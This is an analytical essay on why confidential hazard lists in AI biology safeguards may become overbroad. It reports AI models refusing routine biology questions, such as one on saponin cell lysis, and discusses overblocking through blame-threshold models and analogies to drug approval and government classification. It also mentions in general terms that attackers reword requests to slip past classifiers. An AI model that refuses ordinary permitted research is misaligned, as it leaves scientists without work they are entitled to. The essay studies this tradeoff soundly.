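# Unequal blame and the growth of confidential hazard lists in AI biology safeguards

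## What a confidential hazard list is and who decides what goes on it

Companies that develop large AI models restrict what those models will tell users about biology, because some of the knowledge that helps a scientist make a vaccine could also help someone make a weapon. Such knowledge is called "dual-use". To restrict it, a company needs criteria for which topics, organisms and kinds of request to block, and most companies publish these only in part. A confidential hazard list is any set of criteria, not fully public, for which biological topics, genetic sequences or requests are off limits. It may be a list of terms, a rulebook, or the instructions a company uses to train an automated filter.

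In September 2026 the molecular biologist Joshua Quick asked several AI models to research how saponin, a soap-like plant compound, breaks open mammalian cells. Laboratories use saponin to remove human DNA from a patient's sample so that they can sequence the microbes in it. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds, but its predecessor, Opus 5, answered, as did four models that anyone can download. Quick and his colleague Bede Constantinides described the exchange in *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), a post on Constantinides's website, bede.im. They could see that a safeguard had blocked the question, but not which rule the question had broken. They call this a single example, but an OpenAI customer also complains of more than a year of unpredictable refusals on routine biology tasks in the forum thread *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the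 'Trusted Access'*.

One explanation for such refusals is that the reviewers who draw up the criteria take the blame when something dangerous gets through, but little or none when they block useful research. On this account, they restrict more than they would if they were held responsible for both mistakes, and the list ends up too broad.

### Forms of the list

A developer can first restrict a model by choosing the text it learns from. For example, a model trained on virology papers might be better able to help with harmful biology (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) built a list of terms to keep such text out, which *Deep Ignorance* describes in unusual detail. They started with about 15,000 scientific papers that biosecurity specialists had already marked as close to hazardous topics. A language model extracted technical terms from each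 paper, then checked whether each term on its own was relevant to biological risk. The researchers then compared the marked papers with general biology papers and kept a term only if the marked papers accounted for at least 40% of its occurrences, which left 6,178 terms.

Many of the terms are everyday laboratory vocabulary. A random sample of 100 includes the names of dangerous virus families, but also "bioinformatics", Taq DNA polymerase (the enzyme that copies DNA in a routine test) and a standard broth for growing cells. A document was flagged only if it contained two or more terms. The stricter version of the filter removed every flagged document, while the milder version passed some of them to a classifier, an automated system that labels text as restricted or allowed. O'Brien and colleagues chose to remove too much rather than too little.

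An entry on this kind of list becomes a gap in what the model knows. The user gets a vaguer or poorer answer, with no refusal or notice, and may never learn why. Removing the term from the list later does not change a model that has already been trained. However, O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use the missing knowledge when someone supplied it in the prompt.

Written rules work at a later stage, when a user sends a request. Anthropic calls the rulebook behind its biology classifier a "constitution". Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that staff write rules separating restricted content from allowed content, use them to produce training examples, and then train and test the classifier. When the classifier flags a request to Fable 5, one of the company's most capable models, the system sends it to a weaker model, known as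 a fallback. The user gets a notice and usually still gets an answer. Fortune (2026) contrasted this openness with the limits Anthropic first placed on requests about AI development, which weakened the model's answers without notice to the user.

A flagged request may be blocked instead of being answered by a weaker model. According to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the conversation pauses if the user has turned off automatic switching, and the weaker model's own safeguards may also stop the request. The checks cover everything the model reads, including attached files and search results, so text the user never typed can trigger them.

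Refusals are less closely tied to written rules with a classifier than with a term list. A classifier generalizes from examples, so it can block a question that no rule mentions. Even someone with the rulebook might not be able to tell which rule led to the saponin question being blocked. Anthropic also deliberately sets the boundary wide, so the classifier blocks what the company calls a safety margin of content that is very likely benign.

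The oldest hazard lists are lists of organisms published by governments. The United States keeps a Select Agent List of regulated pathogens and toxins, and the Australia Group, an association of governments, keeps one for export control. Entries on these lists trigger duties for laboratories and exporters, and the lists are also used in AI safeguards. The biosecurity organization SecureBio, for instance, tags questions about Select Agents in its test of AI refusals, so that a developer can set a separate policy for those organisms. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) describes the test and sorts biology questions into a narrow band that models should refuse to answer for all ordinary users, a wider band open only to verified researchers, and a broad remainder that models should always answer.

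Lists of genetic sequences have two uses. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each order with a list of worrying sequences and hold back any that match. Developers of models trained on genomes or proteins, rather than on text, can leave the listed sequences out of the training data, which leaves a gap in what the model learns. The makers of the genome model Evo 2 left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes animals, plants and fungi. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) examines how effective and lasting such omissions are.

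So far, each developer or supplier mostly decides for itself what counts as hazardous, but that may change. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists shared filters for training data and wider screening of DNA orders among its aims. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) reports that more than 100 researchers have endorsed a framework that would govern certain infectious-disease data the way hospitals handle health records. If developers shared a filter, one group's misjudgment would affect every model trained on the filtered data.

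### Why the criteria stay secret

The main reason to keep a hazard list confidential is information hazard, the risk that spreading true information lets someone do harm. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018) point out in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* that warnings can also create this risk, noting that American concern about bioterrorism prompted Al-Qaeda to begin its own biological programme. A public dispute over whether a paper should have been published reveals to hostile readers which approaches experts fear. A complete, current list of what specialists consider most dangerous would let those readers learn this with less effort.

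Known boundaries are also easier to evade. Anthropic argues that sophisticated actors already make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research, and someone who knew the exact rules could word each request to fall just outside them. Secrecy only partly prevents this, because anyone can send many questions and see which ones are blocked. That may be why Anthropic charges for biology requests that its classifier stops before the model answers. The company says the charge is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks on the safeguards.

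SecureBio faced a related problem when it found a topic on which most of the 52 models it tested answered every dangerous question. Marshall and colleagues published the finding but withheld the topic's name.

Secrecy can hinder work on treatments and protect mistaken estimates of danger, as an example from Lewis and colleagues shows. In 2013 researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins did not neutralize, and they kept its genetic sequence out of the public databases. As a result, few other groups could work on a treatment or check the claim. When other laboratories eventually received samples of the bacterium, their results contradicted the original report, both on how new the sequence was and on whether antitoxins worked.

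Developers publish only general headings. Anthropic names virology, toxicology, drug design and molecular design as areas where users should expect fallbacks, and describes the safeguards as "intentionally broad", but it does not publish the constitution. SecureBio publishes its three bands and each model's scores, but gives the full set of questions only to AI developers and biosecurity researchers it has verified. O'Brien and colleagues went further than most by releasing code and a sample of terms. They also report that the makers of their starting dataset had used a blocklist and never shared it.

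### Who the reviewers are

Lewis and colleagues deny that any "bright lines" mark off information that could only do harm, so a person has to judge where an entry belongs. At an AI company that person is usually an employee. Anthropic's staff rewrote the biology constitution in the summer of 2026, after asking for comments from experts inside and outside the company. Employees answer to their managers, who answer to owners, customers and, increasingly, regulators, and these groups do not all want the same thing. A company that sells answers loses something each time it refuses a harmless question, and Quick got his answer elsewhere, in some cases for a few cents.

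Outside biosecurity experts advise, test and write taxonomies. The Star's *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026) describes how an AI company hired David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford University, to probe its product before release. A consultant in that position answers to the client, who decides what to do with the advice. SecureBio's experts are more independent of developers. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* explains that fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote its 542 test questions, and that each question needed consensus approval through three rounds of review. These experts answer to their own organization and have a reputation in the field to protect, but no developer has to adopt their bands.

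Government advisers have done this work the longest, mostly on scientific papers. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) advises the US government, and in late 2011 it recommended against full publication of two studies that had made bird flu more transmissible between mammals. The recommendation started a dispute involving two governments and the World Health Organization. The board answers to the US government and does not make the final decision. Critics complain more that it is slow and opaque than that it is too strict, according to *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (2025), a working paper from the research institute RAND. For its own projects, RAND proposes that researchers assess their findings on a standard form, and that its leaders and an independent review body then check the assessment.

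The categories overlap. Relman has advised both the federal government and a company, and Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The science behind human-AI interactions in biological research* (2025) reports that scientists at a US government laboratory have worked with OpenAI on the groundwork for biology safeguards. None of these arrangements makes the reviewer accountable to the biologist whose question the safeguard blocks. The biologist can send feedback, which Anthropic says helps it narrow the safeguards, but this does not oblige anyone to defend the entry on the list.

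### Missed hazards and overblocking

A reviewer can make two kinds of error. A missed hazard, or false negative, is dangerous material that the list fails to restrict. Relman encountered one when a chatbot told him how to plan a mass killing with a biological agent. Overblocking, or a false positive, is the restriction of material that is harmless or whose benefit exceeds its risk. The saponin question is an example of harmless material. Work on live vaccines can have a benefit that exceeds its risk, but there is a risk because the scientist has to grow the pathogen that the vaccine is meant to protect against. The reviewer has to weigh the two, and competent people will disagree about the answer.

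Sometimes nobody can tell which error, if any, has occurred. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* reports that Anthropic closed the accounts of several scientists in 2026. One had wanted help with a grant proposal to modify the chikungunya virus and study how it spreads and evades immunity. Such research can be legitimate, but the users had also hidden their location and disguised the purpose of their work. Anthropic acted on this combination and admitted that it did not know what they intended. Closing the accounts was overblocking if the users meant no harm, but Anthropic will probably never learn whether they did.

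Developers have begun to report both error rates together. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives figures averaged over all kinds of harm, not just biology: its model refuses or deflects 88.9% of harmful requests and complies with 81.5% of harmless ones. Such figures depend on which requests somebody has already classed as harmful. In SecureBio's test, most of the questions that cautious models wrongly refused were close to the boundary between harmless and harmful, and a different panel might have classed some of them as harmful.

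Complaints about hazard lists tend to combine two claims that need different evidence. The first is that a list is too broad, meaning wider than a reviewer would choose if they bore the consequences of both wrongly including and wrongly omitting an item. Showing this requires comparing the list with some standard at a single moment. The second is that the list keeps growing, which requires comparing it with its own past. A list can start far too broad and then shrink. Anthropic, for example, launched Fable 5 with almost all biology blocked and narrowed the block within months. A list can also grow every year and still be too narrow, if new dangers appear faster than reviewers add them.

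The little evidence on how these lists change over time does not point to steady growth. Marshall and colleagues tested four leading models on the same questions twice within a few months in 2026. On the dangerous questions, the refusal rate rose 28 percentage points for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, fell 15 points for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 12 points for xAI's Grok 4.20, and hardly changed for Claude Opus 4.8. On the harmless questions, no model's refusal rate changed by more than about two points. Refusal rates are an indirect measure, since a company can retune a classifier without changing any rules, and a few months is a short time to see a list grow.

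## How unequal blame lowers the threshold for listing

Written out step by step, the argument that blame makes hazard lists too broad runs as follows.

1. A reviewer decides whether to list each item without knowing for certain whether anyone would misuse it.
2. The reviewer can therefore make two kinds of error, a missed hazard or overblocking, and each costs society something.
3. Other people blame the reviewer for missed hazards much more than for overblocking, relative to the real cost of each.
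4. The reviewer's choices depend at least partly on the blame they expect.
5. The reviewer therefore lists items at a lower probability of misuse than someone who bore the full cost of both errors would.
6. Some items have a probability of misuse that lies between those two levels.
7. Conclusion: the reviewer lists items that someone who bore both costs would leave off, so the list is overbroad.

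A list is therefore overbroad if it includes terms this imaginary reviewer would leave out, however long it is, so a list of fifty terms might be overbroad even though one of ten thousand might be right.

Step 3, asymmetric blame, and step 4 are claims about how people behave, so they need evidence. Step 5 is arithmetic. Step 6 is easy to overlook, but the conclusion fails without it, because even a frightened reviewer would draw up the right list if every topic were either obviously dangerous or obviously harmless. Secrecy supports step 3 rather than being a separate step, since people can hardly blame anyone for an entry they cannot see.

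A lower threshold expands the list only once. Growth year after year needs another cause, such as entries being easier to add than to remove.

### The listing threshold

Let p be the probability that someone will seriously misuse a topic if the model answers questions about it. Call the cost of a miss M and the cost of overblocking B. If the reviewer leaves the topic off the list, society loses pM on average. If the reviewer lists it, society loses B whenever nobody would have misused the topic, which comes to (1 − p)B on average. Listing is the better choice when

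pM > (1 − p)B, which rearranges to p > B / (B + M).

The fraction on the right is the listing threshold, the lowest probability of serious misuse at which the reviewer puts an item on the list. It depends only on how many times worse a miss is than overblocking. If a miss is 99 times worse, the threshold is 1 in 100.

Reviewers who respond to blame follow the same rule, but they weigh the penalties they expect to face for each error instead of the harm it causes. *Judged in Hindsight* (Malladi, 2020) models a regulator whom outsiders judge once the facts are known, with a separate penalty for each kind of error. These penalties can include the chance that anyone notices the error. A reviewer might therefore count only a twentieth of the harm from overblocking, either because the blame for it is mild or because the blame is heavy but people trace only one case in twenty back to the list, and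 secrecy makes cases harder to trace.

In an invented example, a miss does 990 units of harm and overblocking does 10. The threshold for listing is then 10/1,000, or 1%. If the reviewer feels all 990 units from a miss but only 0.5 of the 10 from overblocking, their own threshold is 0.5/990.5, or about 0.05%. The table shows the effect on a set of 1,000 topics.

| Number of topics | Probability of misuse | Expected cost of leaving one off | Expected cost of listing one | Cost of listing one, as the reviewer feels it |
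|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5% | 49.5 | 9.5 | 0.48 |
| 180 | 0.5% | 4.95 | 9.95 | 0.50 |
| 800 | 0.02% | 0.20 | 10.00 | 0.50 |

A reviewer who felt the full harm of both misuse and overblocking would list only the 20 most dangerous topics. A reviewer who feels only a twentieth of the harm from overblocking lists 200. The 180 extra entries block research worth 1,791 to society and avert 891 in expected misuse, a net loss of 900. The reviewer lists them anyway because they bring only about 90 in felt blame, much less than the 891 in misuse they avert.

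An employer could restore the 1% threshold by multiplying the weight the reviewer gives to overblocking by 20, from 0.5 to 10. Dividing the weight given to a miss by 20, from 990 to 49.5, also works, because 0.5/(0.5 + 49.5) is 1%. Both changes produce the same list from the same estimates of p. But the second gives the reviewer less to fear from a miss while leaving little to fear from overblocking. The reviewer then has less reason to study a borderline topic carefully, so the estimates may get worse.

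The formula also assumes that listing a topic prevents all misuse of it, but often it will not, because the same answer is available elsewhere, as it was for Quick's saponin question. If listing prevented only a tenth of the misuse, it would avert 99 for each dangerous topic instead of 990, and the threshold would rise to 10/109, or about 9%. Even the 20 topics at 5% would then not belong on the list.

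### When a single miss could be catastrophic

The verdict on the 180 extra entries assumes that a miss does 990 units of harm. If a miss instead does 99,000, as it might if the knowledge could help someone start a pandemic, the right threshold falls to 10/99,010, or about 0.01%, and all 1,000 topics are above it. Listing one of the 800 least dangerous topics does about 10 units of harm and prevents 19.8 on average, so all 800 belong on the list. The list of 200 that looked too broad is then far too narrow, even though fear of blame helped produce it.

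A broad list therefore does not by itself prove bias. At these stakes, unequal blame would not change the result, because a reviewer who felt only 0.5 of the 10 units of harm from overblocking would still list all 1,000 topics, as would a reviewer who felt all 10.

An increase in M much smaller than a hundredfold would justify the 180 disputed entries. They break even when M reaches 1,990, about twice the original figure, or when their probability of misuse, p, is 1% instead of 0.5%. A critic who calls them overblocking has to be right about M and p to within a factor of about two. Two careful people could easily differ by more than that about how much harm a deliberate epidemic would do.

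However, the objection assumes that the harm from overblocking stays at 10 while the harm from a miss rises, which is doubtful for research on defences. Blocking a topic that matters to vaccine design does more harm when the disease is worse. With M at 99,000 and B at 1,000, the threshold is back at 1%. In the botulinum case described by Lewis and colleagues, for example, secrecy held back work on a treatment. For topics with little defensive use, the objection still holds.

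### Who can estimate the costs and the odds

Nobody is well placed to estimate all three quantities. Working biologists know best how much a refusal hinders their work, but they do not see the list. Epidemiologists can model how many people an outbreak would kill. Estimating p requires judging whether anyone would try to misuse the topic, whether they would succeed, and whether the model's answer would make the difference. Intelligence agencies may know who is trying to build weapons, microbiologists know which steps are hard, and developers can test how much their models help. But a developer may be unable to judge a user's intent even after reading their requests, as Anthropic admitted about the accounts it closed.

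Developers could not quickly find out which side of the 1% threshold the 180 disputed topics were on by leaving them unrestricted and waiting, because an absence of misuse would be weak evidence. If each topic had an independent 0.5% chance of misuse, there would be a 41% chance that nobody misused any of them. That chance would be 16% if the figure for each topic were 1%, and about 3% if it were 2%.

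A reviewer who cannot estimate the odds of misuse at all must still decide how much access to grant. Malladi's regulator, in the same position, chooses the level that minimizes the worst possible criticism. In the simplest version of the model, granting a share y of full access risks a penalty of yM if the product turns out to be harmful, and withholding the rest risks a penalty of (1 − y)B if it turns out to be useful. The larger penalty is smallest when the two are equal, which happens when y = B/(B + M).

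The same fraction as before now sets an amount of access instead of a cut-off. With the example's numbers, a regulator who felt both harms in full would grant 1% of full access, and one who felt a twentieth of the harm from overblocking would grant about 0.05%. Malladi is thinking of measures such as limiting sales to some markets or delaying approval. An AI developer could compromise similarly by opening a topic only to verified researchers. Unequal blame can therefore make access too narrow even when no one claims to know p.

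### The two errors in drug approval

Drug regulators have faced a version of this problem for decades, since they can approve a harmful drug, which corresponds to a missed hazard, or withhold a useful one, which corresponds to overblocking. *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas* (Carpenter and Ting, 2007) gives an example of each from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). One of the agency's epidemiologists attributed between 27,000 and 55,000 deaths to the painkiller Vioxx, which its maker withdrew in 2004. In the other direction, a critic of the agency estimated that the late arrival of a beta-blocker, a type of heart drug, had caused more than 10,000 American deaths a year. Deaths from withholding a drug are hard to count, and Carpenter and Ting warn that this estimate lacked a rigorous statistical method.

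An essay from the Hoover Institution describes a "marked asymmetry" between the two errors. It also cites Donald Kennedy, a former FDA commissioner, who held that individual regulators are not wholly to blame for acting on the incentives they face. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay the Introduction of New Drugs* repeats an example from Henry Miller, who led the agency's review of genetically engineered insulin in the early 1980s. Miller's supervisor agreed that the drug was safe and effective but would not approve it after only four months, because of how that would look if anything went wrong.

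The asymmetry in blame can change. In 1973, Milton Friedman claimed that regulators fear only mistaken approvals. Malladi contrasts this with the political scientist Daniel Carpenter's argument that patient groups have since made withheld drugs much more visible. A drug that one country rejects may also go on sale in another, where people learn how good it is.

Users of AI models would find it harder to organize in this way. Patients who want the same drug know its name and can find one another, but two biologists whose questions are blocked by the same secret entry cannot know that they share a grievance. They can ask another model, but an answer shows only that the information was useful, not that it was safe to give.

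Drug regulators also have better figures for the stakes. In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) used American data on the burden of 25 of the most lethal diseases to work out how large a risk of approving an ineffective drug each clinical trial should accept. They found that the usual limit of 2.5% was much too strict for pancreatic cancer, where it should be 27.9% because patients have little to lose from a failed treatment, and too lax for prostate cancer, where it should be 1.2%. They call criticism of regulators that ignores the burden of disease "uninformed and vacuous", and the same could be said of criticism of a hazard list's length that ignores the harm a missed hazard could do.

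Montazerhodjat and Lo also work backwards from a threshold to how bad each kind of error would have to be to justify it, and the same can be done for a hazard list. A reviewer who lists topics at 0.05% is acting as if a miss were about 2,000 times as bad as overblocking, and a developer could ask whether anyone is willing to defend that figure. Someone might be, but the developer couldn't tell from the ratio whether the reviewer believes in it or is afraid of being blamed.

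The FDA has recently moved towards letting the stakes influence the standard of evidence. Its draft guidance of January 2026 concerns trials that combine new results with earlier evidence. Gelman, van Zwet and Więcek (2026) write in *FDA Draft Guidance for the Use of Bayesian Methods in Clinical Trials* that the agency no longer insists on a fixed limit for false positives when that earlier evidence is substantial, and that it allows companies to use criteria that weigh risks against benefits. They want companies to state their starting assumptions clearly, so that readers can check how much the result depends on them. The public cannot check a confidential list in this way, though someone with access to it could.

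In drug approval, firms decide what to submit partly by guessing what the regulator will accept, so the regulator does not see a random sample of cases. Carpenter and Ting show that this changes which errors the regulator makes. Their finding applies to any list that people learn to anticipate, and users of AI models also adapt. Biologists who expect a refusal may stop asking or switch to another model, while people with bad intentions may reword their requests. Complaints about overblocking could then fall even though the list is just as broad.

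### Oversight through complaints

The threshold formula takes the reviewer's felt costs as given, but economists have also tried to explain where such costs come from. Prendergast (2003), in *The Limits of Bureaucratic Efficiency*, studies officials whose superiors learn of mistakes mainly through complaints. The officials decide who gets a benefit that people want whether or not they should have it. People complain if they are wrongly refused, but not if they are wrongly approved. Complaints often lead to investigations, and officials are penalized when an investigation finds a mistake. Officials can therefore protect themselves by approving too many people.

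Applied directly to hazard lists, this predicts too little blocking, because a biologist has reason to complain about a wrong refusal and a would-be attacker will never complain about getting help. But the direction of the bias depends on whose complaints lead to an investigation. When a model gives out dangerous information, outside testers and journalists can raise the alarm, and governments may follow. A refused biologist can send feedback, but nobody has to act on it. If missed hazards are what lead to investigations, listing becomes the safe choice.

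Suppose a reviewer thinks a topic is harmless and has a 90% chance of being right. Suppose also that every harmful topic the reviewer allows comes to light, but the employer checks only one in ten listed topics. Allowing the topic then carries a 10% chance of a penalty, while listing it carries a 9% chance (10% of 90%). Listing is slightly safer for the reviewer, even though it is the wrong decision nine times out of ten.

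In general, if the reviewer is right with probability q, honesty is the safer course only when

(1 − q) × (chance that a miss leads to an investigation) ≤ q × (chance that the employer checks a listed topic).

This is Prendergast's condition for honest decisions, with the roles reversed. It suggests two remedies: investigate fewer of the mistakes that people complain about, or check more of the decisions nobody complains about. In the example, the employer would have to check at least one listed topic in nine. Prendergast shows that the best policy uses both remedies when officials would otherwise give in. This looks wasteful because superiors ignore some justified complaints and spend time on cases that seem correct. Waiting longer before deciding also helps, because officials who are more certain have less to fear from an investigation.

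In this model, officials gather information carefully only if the penalty for a mistake, combined with the chance of discovery, is large enough to make the work worthwhile. Correcting a hazard list only by reducing the blame for misses could therefore make officials less careful.

Prendergast admits that only one side can complain in the model, and says it fits best where the people harmed by a mistake don't know about it or are too poorly organized to protest. That describes researchers whose AI model has a gap because a developer filtered its training data. It is less true of Fable 5's users, who see a notice when the system switches models and can move to another provider. If Prendergast's model is right, overblocking should be worse where restrictions are hidden from users than where they are visible.

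Other assumptions in the model do not fit hazard lists. In the model, a successful investigation always reveals the right decision, but no audit can establish whether someone would have misused a topic. Prendergast also assumes that the two errors are about equally harmful and that each answer is equally likely to be correct. On a hazard list, dangerous items may be rare and missing one may do enormous harm. Prendergast notes that unequal harms can change who should decide. For example, a person who calls the emergency services should get help without first convincing an official, because a wrong refusal could be so harmful. If wrongly answering a question could cause a catastrophe, the same reasoning could justify restricting first.

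### Avoiding decisions that expose mistakes

Blame can distort a list even when reviewers are not selfish. Leaver (2009), in *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior*, shows how the wish to avoid criticism can lead public-spirited officials to make bad decisions. The officials in the model want to decide correctly, but they also want colleagues or future employers to think they are capable. Some are better judges than others, and each knows their own ability.

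The officials regulate a company and can be tough or generous with it. The company threatens to publicize their mistakes if they are tough and keeps quiet if they are generous. Officials with better judgment still follow it, because they expect exposure to reflect well on them. Weaker ones are sometimes generous against their own judgment, because nobody will find out whether a generous decision was wrong.

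On a hazard list, a reviewer can be shown to be wrong only for allowing a topic. Suppose that able reviewers are right 90% of the time and less able ones 60%, and that dangerous and harmless topics are equally common. The employer initially thinks a reviewer is equally likely to be of either kind, and expects both kinds to follow their own judgment. If the reviewer allows a topic that proves harmless, the employer's estimate of the chance that the reviewer is able rises from 50% to 60%. If the topic proves dangerous, the estimate falls to 20%. If the reviewer lists the topic, the estimate stays at 50%, because nobody learns whether listing was right.

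An able reviewer who judges a topic harmless can expect an average of 56% by allowing it, and a less able reviewer only 44%, so listing the topic is safer for the less able reviewer's reputation. But less able reviewers will not list every topic, because if they did, allowing one would be a sign of ability, and they would want to allow some too.

In the threshold formula, any imbalance in blame lowers the threshold at least a little, but in Leaver's model, officials who care only moderately about their reputation still follow their own judgment. The bias appears only when that concern passes a critical level, so a slight imbalance in blame might do no harm.

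The bias also disappears if outsiders learn about both kinds of mistake or neither. In this model, the bias arises because outsiders see only one kind, not because of secrecy itself. A developer cannot hide every missed hazard, since an attack or a journalist's test may expose one, so keeping the list secret mostly hides overblocking.

The model fits individual reviewers less well than it fits the heads of public agencies Leaver had in mind. Outsiders usually do not know who wrote an entry on a company's list, so the pressure on a reviewer has to come through the employer, who does know and whose own reputation suffers when a miss becomes public.

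The assumption that dangerous and harmless topics are equally common also matters. If dangerous topics are rare, a reviewer who lists a great many topics will look like a poor judge, which gives reviewers a reason to hold back. When the list is confidential, this restrains them only if their employer tracks how many topics each one lists.

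## Unequal blame: the evidence for it and its limits

According to the claim of unequal blame, reviewers are punished when they let a hazard through but not when they block something harmless. Showing that misses attract more blame is not enough to support this claim, because the blame for each kind of error has to be compared with the real harm it causes.

The people who write biology rules for AI companies do so out of public view, so most of the evidence comes from elsewhere. The longest record comes from the US government, whose modern system for classifying documents as secret dates from 1940. Like a confidential hazard list, classification restricts information because of what somebody might do with it, and the people who lose access rarely learn why.

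### Testimony from inside government secrecy

In 1956 a committee appointed by the secretary of defense and led by Charles Coolidge found that superiors in the Defense Department might severely criticize a subordinate for releasing sensitive information but rarely criticized anyone for protecting too much, so subordinates erred on the side of secrecy. Two years later a House subcommittee under John Moss found that the department's officials faced stern punishment for failing to use a secrecy stamp but none for abusing it, even to hide mistakes or dishonesty. The subcommittee had asked about a wartime Navy report on shark attacks that was still secret in 1958 and included an article from a 1916 museum magazine.

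*Reducing Overclassification Through Accountability* (Goitein and Shapiro, 2011) quotes both findings. The findings are investigators' judgements, not counts of reprimands, but they carry some weight because the two bodies had different loyalties. Coolidge reported to the head of the department he criticized, while Moss worked for a Congress that often wanted more information than the department would give.

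Goitein and Shapiro wrote their report for the Brennan Center for Justice, which campaigns for limits on government secrecy, and drew on official inquiries, hearings and conversations with officials. They argue that officials have many incentives to classify and almost none to hold back. Their best-documented point is the lack of punishment for classifying too much. The formal penalties have grown. Under Richard Nixon's executive order, repeat offenders could be reprimanded. Jimmy Carter's added suspension and removal, and Barack Obama's covers officials who overclassify through negligence. Yet Goitein and Shapiro knew of nobody who had lost a job, or even the authority to classify, for overclassifying. Goitein (2023), in *Statement of Elizabeth Goitein*, told a Senate committee the same thing twelve years later.

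Many agencies could not have punished anyone for classifying documents wrongly because they did not check. When the government's classification overseers visited 18 agencies in 2005, seven had no programme for inspecting their own work, and seven more had programmes that never included a review of classified documents. Colleagues seldom challenge classification decisions either. In 2010 officials made nearly 77 million of these decisions, and people with access to the documents formally challenged 722. Goitein and Shapiro calculate that even if only a tenth of the decisions were wrong, colleagues challenged about one wrong decision in 10,000. One challenge may settle the status of many documents, so the comparison overstates how rarely colleagues object, though probably not by enough to account for the low rate.

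Accounts from people who did the disciplining are rarer. In The Bulwark's *The Practical Perils of Overclassification*, a former US intelligence officer admits to disciplining people for mishandling classified documents, even by accident, but never for overclassifying them. This is one person's account, but it matches what Coolidge described almost seventy years earlier.

The evidence that officials suffer for misses is less direct than it looks. Many of the harsh penalties that critics cite, including the criminal cases, are for leaking or mishandling information that someone else had already classified. A reviewer who leaves a topic off a hazard list is more like an official who wrongly decides not to classify a document. Moss's finding applies to such officials, and Goitein told the Senate that officials face harsh penalties if they fail to protect information "later deemed sensitive".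 Neither Moss nor Goitein says how many officials have been punished for an honest misjudgement.

These witnesses don't compare the blame with the harm either. That comparison is unnecessary if overclassifying carries no penalty at all. A reviewer who is indifferent to overblocking has a listing threshold of zero. If overblocking does any harm, that threshold is too low, however bad a miss would be. But Coolidge said "rarely" rather than "never", and a reviewer may also care about the people the list obstructs. Either an occasional penalty or that concern would raise the threshold above zero, though the testimony doesn't show how far.

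### Surveys of defensive decisions

Artinger, Artinger and Gigerenzer (2018), in *C. Y. A*, surveyed 950 managers at all levels of a large German public administration about "defensive decisions", in which a manager chooses the option that protects himself or herself over the one that is best for the organization. On average, managers said that 2.5 of their ten most important decisions in the past year had a defensive component. Eighty per cent reported at least one, and 17% said that at least half of their decisions were defensive.

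Managers passed the survey invitation down the hierarchy, and Artinger and colleagues suspect that superiors who feared embarrassing answers did not forward it. Managers may also have been reluctant to admit making defensive decisions. Either problem would mean that the true figure is higher than the reported one. But the question began with a statement that such decisions are frequent, which may have made respondents more willing to report them. A decision with a "defensive component" was also not necessarily a bad one.

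In the same survey, managers whose teams treated mistakes as something to learn from, instead of looking for someone to blame, reported fewer defensive decisions. The correlation was moderate (−0.31), and both answers came from the same person, so a manager who was unhappy at work might have answered both more negatively. For stronger evidence of a cause, Artinger, Marx-Fleck and colleagues (2025), in *Coping with uncertainty*, ran a later experiment that presented scenarios to 315 managers in a large organization. Defensive decisions increased when people did not feel safe admitting mistakes and their leader also seemed inauthentic. An authentic leader offset the lack of safety. If reviewers react the same way, the same formal penalties could distort one team's hazard list but not another's.

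These results support the claim that people act on the blame they expect, but they are weaker evidence of which way it pushes them. Of the examples the German managers gave, 35% involved avoiding conflict with colleagues or subordinates and 19% giving in to pressure from superiors. Few mentioned legal consequences. To avoid a confrontation, one manager kept a senior colleague who was damaging the team. A reviewer who wants to avoid an argument might list a topic to satisfy a worried colleague, or leave it off to satisfy a sales team. Defensive decisions can also mean taking too much risk, as when investors before the 2008 financial crisis followed everyone else in buying assets they thought were overpriced.

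Battini and Decarolis's *Defensive Administration* uses the term for officials who avoid a useful decision, or make a different one, because they fear a personal loss. These cases are closer to that of a hazard list.

In *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (1986), the political scientist R. Kent Weaver argued that politicians care more about escaping blame for unpopular decisions than about claiming credit for popular ones, because voters react more strongly to losses than to gains of the same size. Christopher Hood, in *The Blame Game* (2011), applied the idea to officials and organizations, which protect themselves by how they present events, whom they delegate to and which procedures they adopt. By Weaver's reasoning, an attack that used a model's answer would provoke more anger than a discovery that a blocked biologist never made, because the attack is a loss and the discovery is only a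 missed gain. This is a reason to expect the pressure to be towards caution.

Weaver was writing about elected politicians, whose critics can see what they have done and vote them out. Critics of a company's reviewers can do neither. The public might react differently to overblocking if it knew about a particular case, such as a patient who died waiting for a drug, because anyone would see that death as a loss.

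### Why blocked research has no obvious victim

Goitein and Shapiro describe the harm from overclassification as certain but dispersed, and unlikely to be traced to any one official. The harm from blocking research is even harder to trace. A biologist may lose an afternoon because of a refusal, or a student may choose another project. If a treatment then arrives two years late, neither the people who would have recovered nor their doctors know that anything delayed it. The reviewer does not know either, and may have changed jobs by then.

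Government records add to the imbalance. American laboratories must report any theft, loss or accidental release of any agent on the government's Select Agent List. According to Morse (2015), in *Pathogen Security*, they filed 727 such reports between 2004 and 2010, none of which involved theft. The FBI even investigated the one confirmed loss in 3,412 shipments, a fungus, and concluded that a shipping facility had destroyed it. But when Morse looked for research that the rules had prevented, he found mostly anecdotes.

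Inquiries sometimes trace a disaster back to secrecy. The commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 found that agencies had failed to share what they knew. The CIA, for example, had not told the FBI that one of the future hijackers had entered the United States. The commission named excessive secrecy as part of the problem, but it took nearly 3,000 deaths and an official investigation for overclassification to attract even this blame. The blame also fell on the system, and the commission observed that nobody has to bear the long-term consequences of classifying too much.

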